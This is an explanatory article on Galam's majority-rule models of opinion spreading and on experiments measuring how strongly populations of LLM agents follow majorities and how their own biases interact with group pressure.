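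| Group size | Share A needs to win if ties go to B |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 6 | 65% |

In pairs, A survives only where both members already choose it, so p' = p² and a single B eventually converts everyone. Gärtner and Zehmakan (2019), in *Phase Transition in Democratic Opinion Dynamics*, proved that each larger group size has exactly one threshold, and that the threshold for even sizes falls as groups grow, since larger groups tie less often.

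Galam's main example mixes group sizes. In each round, 20% of people are alone, groups of two, three and four contain 20% each, and groups of five and six contain 10% each. The threshold is 74%, so a reform that starts with 70% support loses its majority in the sixth round and has no supporters left after the eleventh. Galam suggested that this could take less than two weeks if people discussed the reform once a day.

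Ties need not always go the same way. Let k be the probability that a tied group chooses A. For groups of four,

p' = p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) + 6kp²(1 − p)²

Galam (2008), in *Sociophysics*, a review of his own models, gives a general formula for the threshold, from which these values follow:

| Chance that a tie goes to A (k) | Share A needs to win |
|---|---|
| 0 | 77% |
| 0.25 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
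| 0.75 | 33% |
| 1 | 23% |

When k is 1/2, the formula reduces to 3p² − 2p³, so groups of four that break ties with a fair coin behave exactly like groups of three. A slight bias in the coin moves the threshold considerably. At k = 0.4, for example, a side with 55% support loses.

### What could break a tie among LLM agents

*Will Trump win again in the 2020 election?* (Galam, 2020) attributes how evenly divided groups break ties to prejudices that people are mostly unaware of. Galam supposes that such a group believes it is choosing at random, while the topic tips the choice. The same people might reject a reform because they prefer the status quo but choose a new gadget because they like novelty.

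Several biases in LLM agents could act like the tie-breaking bias in Galam's model. An LLM may favour a particular word or letter, or whichever option the prompt lists first. On a factual question, it may rely on what it learned in training, as with the goldfish. A prompt that describes B as the current policy could produce something close to Galam's inertia principle. In each case, k is the probability that an agent adopts A at m = 0. If an agent shown an even split chose A in 150 of 200 replies, k would be 0.75, and in groups of four A could win from any initial share above a third.

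If the prompt tells agents their own current verdict, they may keep it when the group is tied. The group then stays split two against two, which on average has the same effect as breaking the tie with a fair coin toss.

Leaving an agent's own verdict out of the prompt has a larger effect, because Galam's individuals count themselves as members of the group. An agent in a group of three would then see only two verdicts, and these tie whenever the other two members disagree. The new share becomes

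p' = p² + 2kp(1 − p)

With k = 1/2, p' = p, so the initial majority no longer has any advantage and only chance moves the population. If k is even slightly above 1/2, A tends to win from any start in a large population. An experiment that sorted memoryless agents into groups of three and showed each agent only the other two would therefore not test Galam's rule, even if every agent followed the majority it saw.

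### Contrarians

In *Contrarian Deterministic Effect* (2004), Galam added individuals who adopt the opposite of whatever their group has decided. If they make up a share c of the population, the equation for groups of three becomes

p' = (1 − c)(3p² − 2p³) + c(1 − 3p² + 2p³)

The first term counts ordinary members of groups that chose A, and the second counts contrarians from groups that chose B. The effect is easier to see in terms of the collective opinion:

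m' = (1 − 2c)(3m − m³)/2

One fixed point is m = 0. The others satisfy

m² = (1 − 6c)/(1 − 2c)

and they exist only if c is below 1/6, or about 17%. With 10% contrarians, m settles near +0.71 or −0.71, which means that about 85% of the population choose one option and 15% the other. The initial majority still wins, though full consensus is impossible with any contrarians at all. The process also takes longer. From a start of 45% for A, it needs 17 rounds instead of 8 to settle, and after eight rounds A still has 31%.

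When c exceeds 1/6, a small lead shrinks in every round, so the population approaches an even split from any start. Individuals keep changing sides, so this is disorder rather than polarisation. The critical share of contrarians rises with group size. Galam's formula puts it at about 23% for groups of five (the paper prints 0.33, apparently by mistake) and 30% for groups of nine. *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) made contrarian behaviour depend on how the group is divided.

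Contrarians and biased ties have a stronger effect together. Suppose that groups of four give every tie to B and that 10% of individuals reject their group's decision. If p is A's share, its share after one round is p' = 0.1 + 0.8(4p³ − 3p⁴), which has only one fixed point, near 10%. Even if everyone starts with A, its share drops to 90% in the first round and below half in the eighth. *Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in opinion dynamics* (Galam, 2025) mapped such combinations for groups of two, three and four. For most of them, the outcome did not depend on initial support.

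### Inflexible agents

An inflexible agent never changes its verdict, but counts towards its group's majority like any other member. In *The role of inflexible minorities in the breaking of democratic opinion dynamics*, Galam and Jacobs (2007) worked out the consequences for groups of three.

Suppose that a share a of the population is inflexible and chooses A, while everyone else follows the majority. The only change to the original rule concerns an inflexible A grouped with two Bs, who would otherwise have switched. A randomly chosen individual is in this position with probability a(1 − p)², so

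p' = 3p² − 2p³ + a(1 − p)²

Subtracting p from both sides and factorising gives

p' − p = (1 − p)(2p² − (1 + a)p + a)

Consensus on A, at p = 1, is always a fixed point. The other two come from the quadratic:

p = (1 + a ± √(1 − 6a + a²))/4

The smaller solution is the share at which A settles if it loses, and the larger one is the share it must exceed to win. With 15% inflexible As, these are 20% and 37.5%. As a rises they move towards each other, and they meet when 1 − 6a + a² = 0, that is, at

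a = 3 − 2√2 ≈ 0.172

Above this share, A wins whatever its initial support, because nothing stops its growth, but winning can take many rounds. Galam and Jacobs modelled a population in which 20% were inflexible As and everyone else started with B. A needed 15 rounds to reach a majority, then only six more to reach consensus. For much of the first ten rounds, its share rose by less than two percentage points per round, so an observer who stopped there could easily have concluded that B had won.

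When both sides have equal numbers of inflexible agents, the initial majority keeps its lead as long as each side's inflexible agents make up less than 25% of the population, but the minority never disappears. At 25% or more, the population moves to an even split. At least half of its members are then fixed in two opposing camps while the rest keep switching, so the result combines polarisation with disorder. Contrarians remove the majority when they make up only a sixth of the population, whereas these inflexible agents must make up at least half.

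A small imbalance changes this. If 15% of agents are inflexible for B and 17% for A, A can win with 47% initial support. If A's inflexible share rises to 20.5%, the threshold disappears and A takes the majority whatever its initial support.

### How long consensus takes

The number of rounds barely depends on the size of the population if all groups meet at once. In groups of three, when A is rare, p' is roughly 3p², so a share of 1% falls to 0.03% and then to less than one in a million. If A starts at 45%, the expected number of As drops below one after seven rounds in a population of 50, eight in a population of 1,000, and ten in a population of a million.

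Gärtner and Zehmakan proved that, for groups of three or more, the time to consensus grows as log log N, where N is the population size, provided that the population does not start too close to the threshold. For pairs whose ties go to B, the time grows as log N. The slowest case is a population that starts with one B, because the number of Bs can at most double in each round. Starting from one B among 1,000 individuals, it would take about ten rounds for half of them to hold B.

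Individuals who spend a round alone also slow consensus. *Neighborhood models of minority opinion spreading* (Tessone, Toral and colleagues, 2004) simulated populations of 1,000 to a million with groups of up to four, in which 10% of people were alone in any round. Because someone who is alone cannot be outvoted, when the side that wins ties is close to consensus, the number of remaining opponents falls only to about a tenth of its previous value each round. The time to consensus again grows as log N.

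Many experiments on LLM agents update one agent at a time, for which the nearest equivalent is a model in which one group meets at a time. Krapivsky and Redner solved this case for groups of three in *Dynamics of Majority Rule in Two-State Interacting Spins Systems* (2003). In a large population of N individuals, consensus takes about ln N time units from an unequal start and 2 ln N from an even split, where each individual takes part in one meeting per unit on average. For 1,000 individuals, that is roughly 7 or 14 units, or about 2,300 or 4,600 meetings. Zanette (2009), in *A note on the consensus time of mean-field majority-rule dynamics*, found one exception. If group sizes vary so widely that they have no finite average, a single meeting of the whole population usually produces consensus.

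Krapivsky and Redner also calculated how often the minority wins by chance. If 23 of 50 individuals start with A, A wins about 28% of the time. If 460 of 1,000 do, the proportion is the same but A wins only about 0.6% of the time. Tessone and colleagues found that the outcome is similarly uncertain near the threshold in Galam's original model, over a range of p that shrinks as 1/√N. For populations of the size that LLM experiments often use, the model therefore predicts only the probability that each side wins when p is near the threshold.

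### What the rule leaves out

Individuals in Galam's model respond only to how many people hold each opinion, so two people with poor arguments always convert a third who has a good one. They have no memory, so losing ten votes in a row affects them no more than losing one. Someone barely persuaded of A gives it up as readily as someone certain of it. Adding inflexible agents corrects this only crudely, by dividing the population into those who always yield to a majority and those who never do.

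The reshuffling also removes lasting neighbours. The equations work because everyone's next group is a random sample of the population, as a mean-field prediction assumes. Tessone and colleagues instead gave individuals fixed places and let them meet only those nearby, and the threshold shrank towards zero as the population grew. In a large enough population, the side that wins ties will have a cluster somewhere that is big enough to spread, however few supporters it has overall. Li and Zehmakan (2023), in *Graph-Based Generalization of Galam Model*, found that consensus on a ring takes time proportional to N², compared with log N when anyone can meet anyone.

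Galam's result can still hold when people move around. In *Percolation and Galam Theory of Minority Opinion Spreading* (2002), Dietrich Stauffer let individuals wander on a grid and discuss the reform with whoever was next to them. The reform still failed, although half the population supported it at the start.

### Does the model explain real votes?

In the 2002 paper, Galam calls his model "very crude" but uses it to interpret two referendums on European treaties. French voters only narrowly approved the Maastricht treaty after an easy victory had seemed certain, and Irish voters unexpectedly rejected the Nice treaty. His 2008 review lists successful predictions. The most specific is the French rejection of the European constitution in 2005, which he forecast months ahead and against general expectations.

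One objection is that nobody had observed the mechanism. *The Galam Model of Minority Opinion Spreading and the Marriage Gap* (2007) argues that asking whether tied groups really adopt the favoured opinion is more important than calculating the threshold. A correct forecast doesn't show that they do, since voters might have rejected the constitution for many other reasons. Galam's 2008 review accepts that the predictive power of sociophysics, the application of physics to social behaviour, is still unproven.

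A second problem is that the model does not define how long a round lasts. In 2002 Galam assumed about one round a day, so that a debate could reach consensus within two weeks. In the 2004 paper on contrarians, consensus would take much longer than an election campaign, so people vote before reaching it. Either assumption may be reasonable, but choosing between them after a vote makes it easier to fit the model to the result.

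That paper attributes the near-ties in the American election of 2000 and the German election of 2002 to contrarians, and predicts that such results will become common. In *From 2000 Bush-Gore to 2006 Italian elections* (2007), Galam counts the close German vote of 2005 and the Italian vote of 2006 as confirmations. George W. Bush's clear victory in 2004 did not fit the prediction. Galam attributes it to a videotape from Osama bin Laden that appeared days before the election, and claims that a vote two weeks later would have been another near-tie. No one can check that claim, and a forecast that allows such exceptions is very hard to refute.

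The clearest test of the model came from two forecasts about Donald Trump. In *The Trump phenomenon, an explanation from sociophysics* (2016), published before the election, Galam argued that Trump's provocations could help him win. They cost him supporters, but they also stirred up prejudices that would tip evenly split groups in his favour. In groups of four, this could lower the share of support he needed to win from 77% to 23%. Trump won that election, but he lost in 2020, when Galam had again forecast his victory. The referees' reports on the second paper came after the election, and Galam published it with the wrong forecast and an added note on what had failed.

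One referee objected that Galam had estimated the numbers of inflexible voters and the direction of their prejudices from personal impressions. Galam replied that no such data existed, and that this was a weakness in current knowledge about voters, not in the paper. He also argued that the forecast had nearly been right. Joe Biden won by about seven million votes nationally, but if some 21,500 of his voters in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin had switched, the electoral college would have tied. Galam thought that he had slightly overestimated the number of inflexible Trump supporters and that the model was sound.

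The reply shows that the forecast was of little use in advance. In one of the paper's examples, a difference of one percentage point in the share of inflexible voters changes the eventual result from 51% to 49%. Nobody could estimate that share so precisely from impressions, so the model was compatible with either winner. With LLM agents, before running the population, the experimenter can set the number of inflexible agents and contrarians, measure how the agents settle ties, and count the rounds.

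## How strongly do LLM agents follow a majority?

Some LLM agents join even a slight majority most of the time, while others choose almost at random. In a 2024 study, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, De Marzo and colleagues measured this tendency in ten LLMs with a single number, the majority force β. If β is high enough for the size of the group, the agents reach consensus on a choice that has no right answer, even though the prompt contains no instruction to agree. The study tested LLMs from 2023 and 2024. One of its main findings was that β falls as the group grows, but this does not hold for several newer LLMs.

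### Fifty agents and two letters

In the 2024 study, memoryless agents chose between the letters k and z after seeing every other agent's current choice. The study used neutral letters because a shared preference can look like mutual influence. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) placed three small LLMs (Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4 Mini and Mistral 7B) on a grid and found that most of the apparent consensus came from a bias all the agents shared.

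De Marzo and colleagues ran groups of 50 agents 20 times with each of five LLMs, stopping each run once the agents had answered ten times on average. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached consensus in all 20 runs. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did, and their majorities rose and fell erratically. Llama 3 70B moved clearly towards consensus but did not reach it before the runs ended.

### The adoption curve

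The researchers also recorded how often an agent chose the first option at each value of the collective opinion m. For nine of the ten LLMs, the adoption probability followed an S-shaped curve:

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from −1 to +1 and is nearly a straight line around 0. Equivalently, the odds of choosing A over B are e^(2βm) to 1. Suppose an agent sees a 60:40 split, so that m = 0.2, and joins the majority 70% of the time. Its odds of doing so are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, so β is ln(2.33)/0.4, or about 2.1. At β = 0, the agent chooses A or B with equal probability. As β increases, the curve approaches a strict majority vote, in which the agent always joins the larger side, however small its lead.

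The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against slight majorities. Changing the pair of letters or sampling the LLM's words more randomly made little difference, but changing the wording of the prompt sometimes did. Two of five wordings gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve that the formula doesn't fit, and one wording had a similar but milder effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The value of β therefore depends on both the LLM and the prompt.

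S-shaped curves also appear in other tasks, though not always centred on an even split. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents running on Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B were told how many of ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature. Qwen2.5-3B agents had a 50% chance of adopting a plausible claim when three expert peers endorsed it, but when the peers were unreliable, it took about nine. Agents with a highly sceptical persona never adopted it. In the formula, a shifted midpoint corresponds to a bias h, which the neutral letters are meant to remove.

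### Why β = 1 separates disorder from agreement

For this curve, the mean-field prediction of the next collective opinion, 2P(m) − 1, equals tanh(βm). The expected change in m per round is therefore

tanh(βm) − m

For small m, tanh(βm) is close to βm, so the change is about (β − 1)m. A slight lead therefore grows if β is above 1 but shrinks if β is below 1, in which case the population stays disordered around an even split.

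The same threshold appears in the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which every atom responds to the average direction of all the others and β is the inverse of temperature. Heating the magnet past a critical point destroys the alignment. In August 2026, El and colleagues varied a temperature parameter in models fitted to their networks of agents to test for the same kind of transition. Every combination of LLM and question set was on the ordered side of the critical point.

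A β above 1 guarantees a majority but not consensus. The collective opinion m settles where m = tanh(βm), and it always stays below 1 because an agent that sees a unanimous group still dissents with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)).

| β | Chance of joining a 60% majority | Share on the larger side once settled | Chance of dissent when all others agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 50% | 27% |
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 12% |
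| 1.5 | 65% | 93% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 69% | 98% | 1.8% |
| 3.75 | 82% | 99.9% | 0.06% |

A finite group can still reach consensus at a moment when nobody happens to dissent. Near consensus, each of N agents dissents with a probability of about e^(−2β), so the expected number of dissenters is N × e^(−2β). This falls to one when

β = ½ ln N

De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of the fluctuations in m. The threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents, 2.6 for 200 and 3.5 for 1,000. Between β = 1 and this threshold, the population stays near consensus, and the dissenters change from round to round.

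Above the threshold, the time to reach consensus grows only with the logarithm of N, because picking agents at random takes about ln N rounds to reach them all. Below it, the time grows exponentially with N. At β = 1.5, for example, about 7% of agents dissent at any moment. If they dissent independently, the chance that none do is about 3% with 50 agents and less than one in a million with 200.

Consensus may not last. At β = 2, a unanimous group of 50 would still produce about one dissenting answer per round, so a result such as "consensus in all 20 runs" depends partly on when the experimenter stops each run.

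### How close is the curve to Galam's rule?

When a whole population updates at once, the measured curve gives m' = tanh(βm), while Galam's groups of three give

m' = (3m − m³)/2

At an even split (m = 0), the response curve has a slope of β for an LLM agent and 1.5 for a person who meets two random others and goes along with the majority of the three. An LLM agent with β = 1.5 therefore responds like that person when the group is close to evenly split.

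With a share c of contrarians, the slope of Galam's rule becomes 1.5(1 − 2c), which falls to 1 at the critical share of 1/6. This is the same boundary as β = 1. At this boundary, Galam's rule becomes m − m³/3, which differs from tanh(m) only in the fifth and higher powers of m.

They diverge as the tendency to follow the majority becomes stronger:

| Slope at m = 0 (β for the LLM curve) | Contrarians in Galam's groups of three | Settled majority, Galam | Settled majority, LLM curve |
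|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 10% | 85% | 83% |
| 1.35 | 5% | 94% | 89% |
| 1.5 | none | 100% | 93% |

Without contrarians, the population in Galam's model reaches full consensus, while about 7% of LLM agents with the same slope still dissent. The model predicts well whether a small lead among LLM agents will grow, but poorly whether the last few dissenters will disappear.

Larger groups can represent a β above 1.5, which is the limit for groups of three. The slope is 1.875 for groups of five and about 3.7 for groups of 21. A β of 3.75 reproduces the time GPT-4 Turbo agents needed to agree, so they responded to a slight lead roughly as if each had polled a group of 21, even when the list contained hundreds of names.

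### The critical group size

For most of the LLMs in the 2024 study, β fell as the group grew. The β needed for consensus, ½ ln N, rises at the same time. The two meet at a critical group size, beyond which consensus becomes extremely slow:

| LLM | Critical group size | β at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 |
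| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | more than 1,000 | above 3.5 |

The university's announcement of the journal article, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* on AlphaGalileo, gives the same range, about 30 to 1,000. Other accounts use the looser criterion β = 1, which produces larger sizes, such as 50 for Llama 3 70B. The evidence for the largest groups is limited, because the researchers timed GPT-4 Turbo in three runs with 500 agents and in only one with 1,000.

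In another experiment, De Marzo and colleagues started with 150 agents running on Llama 3 70B. Whenever a group failed to agree within ten rounds, the researchers split it according to the agents' latest choices and started again with each part. The groups eventually became small enough to agree, and one group of 25 did so quickly.

AlphaGalileo describes groups above the critical size as splitting into two factions that each stick to their decision. That would be polarisation, which memoryless agents on a single LLM cannot sustain when they all see one another. The experimenters created the splits, and without their intervention the group would have remained in disorder or near-consensus, with individual agents still switching opinions.

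### Can the agents see who is ahead?

Researchers disagree about why β should fall in larger groups. An agent that responded only to the ratio of opinions would have the same β for a 60:40 split in a list of 50 as in a list of 500. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, argues that some LLMs fail to detect slight majorities in long lists, and that the critical group size is a limit of perception.

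Itkin gave the 2024 prompt to six LLMs. When three quarters of the list favoured one option, the agents always chose it, however long the list was. Only slight majorities lost their effect as the list grew. When Itkin added the exact count of each option to GPT-4o's prompt, the model's β no longer declined. Adding the counts made no difference to DeepSeek-chat, whose β had not declined without them.

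| LLM | β as the group grows | Size at which β falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | stays at the top of the measurable range | none |
| GLM-5.2 | stays at the top of the measurable range | none |
| DeepSeek-chat | stays at about 1.9 | none |
| GPT-4 Turbo | declines slowly | about 1,600 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | declines | about 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | declines | about 900 |

The sizes in the last column are rough. Itkin warns that the method overestimates β in small groups, and does not claim to match the earlier absolute values. The difference between LLMs that show a decline and those that don't is better supported.

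The earlier study contains evidence that LLMs' failure to follow a majority is not purely a failure to perceive it. De Marzo and colleagues asked LLMs to name the more frequent letter in a sequence, without mentioning friends or opinions. In sequences of 501 letters, with one letter's share between 40% and 60%, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4o 76%. Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow a majority even in a group of 20. If GPT-4o's mistakes follow the usual S-curve, 76% corresponds to a β of about 6, roughly twice what 500 agents need for consensus. By this measure, GPT-4o identifies majorities accurately enough to reach consensus in groups far larger than 80.

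The comparison is not exact, because a string of letters is easier to read than a list of named friends. But an earlier version of the test used the list of friends and asked GPT-4 Turbo which opinion the majority supported. Its answers followed the majority much more closely than when it had to choose an opinion to support, though they also became less reliable as the list grew.

Itkin ran a similar check on GPT-4o, which showed no decline with group size when asked only which opinion was more common. Itkin takes this as support for the perceptual explanation, because it suggests that the effect of adding a count was not simply due to a longer prompt. The result fits the rival explanation at least as well. If GPT-4o can find the majority in a long list when asked to, the decline must arise partly from how it uses the list when asked to choose. The two explanations are compatible, since an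 explicit count may make the majority both easier to see and harder to disregard.

A large group of LLM agents may not reach full consensus even if their β never declines. Itkin calls DeepSeek-chat's critical size infinite because its β of 1.9 is above 1. With that β, a population of 1,000 would settle with about 97% on one side, leaving 27 dissenters. Under the stricter threshold, which requires β to exceed ½ ln N, full consensus would become unlikely above about 45 agents.

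### Newer and more capable LLMs

De Marzo and colleagues measured β again in May 2026, using Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500, and found that it stayed level or rose slightly with group size. They suggest that a longer list may make the pressure to conform more noticeable. The newer LLMs may not be the only reason for the change, because these agents chose between political positions instead of letters, on only three topics, and the prompt called the others AI assistants instead of friends. However, Itkin used the original prompt with Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 and found a similar trend. It now seems that β falls with group size only in certain LLMs.

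In some experiments, larger groups are better at settling on one answer. In August 2026, researchers at City St George's, University of London, reported results from a naming game, in which agents try to settle on a common word. The outcome was more predictable in larger populations for every LLM and pair of words tested. The size at which it became almost certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand. This is the minimum size for a nearly certain outcome, whereas the critical size in the 2024 study is the maximum size for consensus. Both limits can occur because chance matters less in a larger population, whether or not its agents can read a long list. Baumann and Starnini found that on networks, where agents see only their neighbours, the agents' responses depend on how many neighbours they have.

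The 2024 study also linked majority-following to general ability. The critical group size rose roughly exponentially with an LLM's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and five other measures of ability showed a similar pattern. Itkin puts the correlation with MMLU at about 0.75. The amount of text an LLM can process at once was a weaker predictor, with a correlation with β of 0.49, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of ten LLMs.

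Ten LLMs from three companies are a small sample, and the pattern has clear exceptions. For example, the study's version of GPT-4o came out a month after its version of GPT-4 Turbo, but had a critical size less than a tenth as large. The 2026 measurements allow a cleaner comparison, between larger and smaller LLMs of the same family. In all three families that De Marzo and colleagues compared (Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Qwen2.5), the larger LLM had the higher β on most topics, but the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5.

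The relationship between an LLM's capability and how closely it follows others can reverse when a question has a right answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested twelve LLMs with seven peers who gave a wrong answer. The smallest LLMs, with up to 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), went along with the peers 27.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% for those with 27 billion or more. A more capable LLM may follow others more closely when it has no other information, but less closely when it can answer correctly on its own.

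The same experiment offers some support for a majority rule among the smaller LLMs. As more of the seven peers gave the right answer, the smallest LLMs' rate of conformity barely changed until the two sides were nearly equal. They conformed 25.2% of the time when two peers were right, but only 3.5% when four were. Galam's individuals would have switched at the same point, but would have conformed every time until then.

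### Is there a Dunbar's number for LLM agents?

De Marzo and colleagues compare the critical group size with Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many personal relationships one person can maintain. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar derived it from the relation between brain structure and group size in primates. De Marzo and colleagues put the number at about 200, while AlphaGalileo gives 150 to 200. By this comparison, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinate "beyond human scale".

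The two numbers measure different things. The human figure concerns relationships, which require remembering particular people and past dealings with them. The LLM agents remember nothing and see each other only as random names beside a letter. Because the human figure does not come from people who read a list of choices and picked one, it provides no human β to compare with that of the LLMs. People who saw a running count might well agree in much larger groups. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), De Marzo warns against a related misreading: "Majority-following is a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself". The experiment involves no division of labour and no reasoning about what others intend.

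The group-size limit for an LLM also depends heavily on how agreement is defined. DeepSeek-chat's limit is about 45, well below Dunbar's number, if every agent has to agree, but it is larger than any human group if a lasting majority is enough. Under the majority definition, adding one sentence with the count to GPT-4o's prompt removes its limit. That limit is therefore much less fundamental than Dunbar's number, which is meant to reflect a constraint of the human brain.

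## When does an LLM's own preference override the group?

An LLM's own preference overrides the group when it is too strong for an opposing majority to last. In May 2026, De Marzo and colleagues calculated the required strength, which rises with the majority force β. Below that strength, the starting split decides the outcome, and agents can stay for a very long time with an option they would have rejected if they had started evenly split.

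### Bias as extra votes

The neutral letters k and z gave agents almost nothing to go on except each other. On real questions LLMs have leanings of their own, for example towards renewable energy over fossil fuels. De Marzo and colleagues describe such a leaning with one more number in the adoption curve, the bias h:

P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

The bias h has the same units as the collective opinion m. If h is 0.2, the agent responds as an unbiased agent would if another 10% of the population had switched from B to A. It is undecided at m = −0.2, when 60% of the others choose B. The sign of m + h determines which option the agent favours, and the majority force, which multiplies this sum, determines how reliably the agent chooses that option.

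With β = 2, the chance that an agent chooses A is:

| Share of the others choosing A | m | h = 0 | h = 0.2 | h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 69% | 77% |
| 40% | −0.2 | 31% | 50% | 60% |
| 5% | −0.9 | 2.7% | 5.7% | 8.3% |

In the last row, agents with h = 0.2 and h = 0.3 both nearly always join the majority for B. Yet a population of agents with h = 0.2 stays with B, while one with h = 0.3 ends up at A.

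A bias above 1 outweighs a unanimous group. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (May 2026) reports such a case among agents on a grid, each of which saw its four neighbours' answers and answered yes or no. At the lowest sampling temperature (which controls how randomly an LLM picks its words), the fit for Llama 3.1 8B corresponds to a β of about 1.4 and a bias h of about 2. By that fit, an agent follows its own preference 94% of the time when all four neighbours disagree with it.

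### How strong the preference has to be

The mean-field prediction for the next collective opinion is now tanh[β(m + h)], so the population settles where

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

If the agents prefer A, h is positive. For β = 2 and h = 0.2, this equation has three solutions, at m = −0.87, −0.43 and +0.98. The outer two are stable. A population that starts above the middle solution moves to +0.98, and one that starts below it moves to −0.87. As h increases, the middle solution and the lower stable solution move towards each other. At a critical bias h_c they merge and disappear, and only the solution on the preferred side remains.

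To find h_c, picture the curve tanh[β(m + h)] and the straight line m on one graph. The solutions are the points where they cross. When two solutions merge, the curve only touches the line, so at that point its slope equals the line's slope, which is 1. The slope of the curve is β(1 − tanh²[β(m + h)]), and at a solution the tanh equals m. Therefore

β(1 − m²) = 1, which gives m = −√(1 − 1/β)

Solving the first equation for h gives h = artanh(m)/β − m, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Putting in the value of m gives

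h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

Physicists call this boundary the spinodal line. It exists only when β is above 1, because a weaker majority force cannot sustain a majority even without a bias.

| β | h_c |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.77 |

The critical bias approaches 1 as β grows but never reaches it, so an LLM that follows majorities more closely needs a stronger preference to override one.

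For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881, so h_c = 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. The two biases in the earlier table lie on either side of this value. If 95% of the population starts with B and everyone updates at once, m develops as follows:

| Round | h = 0.2 | h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| 1 | −0.89 | −0.83 |
| 2 | −0.88 | −0.79 |
| 4 | −0.87 | −0.72 |
| 6 | −0.87 | −0.65 |
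| 8 | −0.87 | −0.53 |
| 10 | −0.87 | −0.27 |
| 11 | −0.87 | +0.06 |
| 12 | −0.87 | +0.62 |
| 13 | −0.87 | +0.95 |
| 14 | −0.87 | +0.99 |

An experiment stopped after eight rounds would show a large majority for B in both populations. The second population stays near m = −0.7 for a while because the curve still almost touches the line there, so each step is small. The inflexible minority in Galam and Jacobs's model also wins slowly because its 20% share is just above the 17% at which two fixed points merge.

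These calculations leave out chance, which in a finite population eventually ends the majority for B even when h is 0.2. To move m from −0.87 across the dividing line, 11 of 50 agents have to switch, or 44 of 200. The usual escape-time formula for the Curie–Weiss magnet gives an average wait of under a hundred rounds for 50 agents and tens of thousands for 200. Physicists call such a state metastable because it lasts very long even though the agents' bias favours another. De Marzo and colleagues write that these states can persist indefinitely, which is fair for large populations but too strong for small ones near the boundary.

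### A hundred pairs of opinions

De Marzo and colleagues measured β and h for nine LLMs on 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political, such as globalism and nationalism, and a few were matters of taste, such as pizza and pasta. Seven were open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini, were commercial. The formula fitted nearly all combinations of LLM and opinion pair.

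The main example uses 50 agents on Gemma 3 27B, who chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even split, the population always moved towards the first option. When it started at m = −0.4, with 70% on the second option, some runs moved towards the first and others towards the second. At −0.8, almost every run ended on the second. A deterministic rule would have a single threshold somewhere in that range, but with only 50 agents, chance can send runs that start near the threshold either way.

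With the same LLM, every run on renewable energy versus fossil fuels ended at renewable energy, regardless of how it started. Llama 3.1 8B's outcome on the gender question did not depend on the start either. Whether the group can override an LLM's preference therefore depends on both the LLM and the topic.

De Marzo and colleagues found that more than 60% of the pairs fell inside the metastable region for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (labelled "Gemini") and 30% for GPT-5 mini (labelled "ChatGPT"). They ran the last two, both small models, with little or no reasoning, so those figures are weak evidence about the larger versions or the strongest LLMs of late 2026. The percentages also depend on which topics the researchers chose, and a list with more one-sided questions would have produced lower ones.

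To test the boundary, the researchers drew 20 random pairs of options for each LLM and ran ten populations per pair, starting each with 95% of agents on the option the LLM disfavours. Populations below the boundary mostly stayed on that option, and those above it returned to the preferred one. Since β and h came from the responses of single agents, the test used individual behaviour to predict the outcomes of 1,800 group runs.

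The boundary is less useful for topics close to it. When De Marzo and colleagues reworded the prompt's introduction in five ways, the curve kept its shape, but β and h shifted enough to move some pairs across the boundary. In the three LLMs they tested at several group sizes, β did not fall in larger groups but the bias tended to shrink, so a larger group is somewhat easier to keep on the side the LLM disfavours.

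De Marzo and colleagues call this outcome "collective misalignment". The term covers any population that settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start, whether the question is about pasta or politics. Whether the outcome is harmful depends on the question and on whether the LLM's original preference was a good one.

### Why the past matters

If two stable states exist, a population's current make-up doesn't determine which one it is in. De Marzo and colleagues demonstrated this by temporarily adding inflexible agents to a population. After those agents were removed, the population stayed on the new side on some topics and returned to its preferred option on others. The outcome depends on whether the population has one stable state or two. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, a population pushed below m = −0.43 will remain near −0.87, whereas with h = 0.3 there is no second stable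 state and it drifts back.

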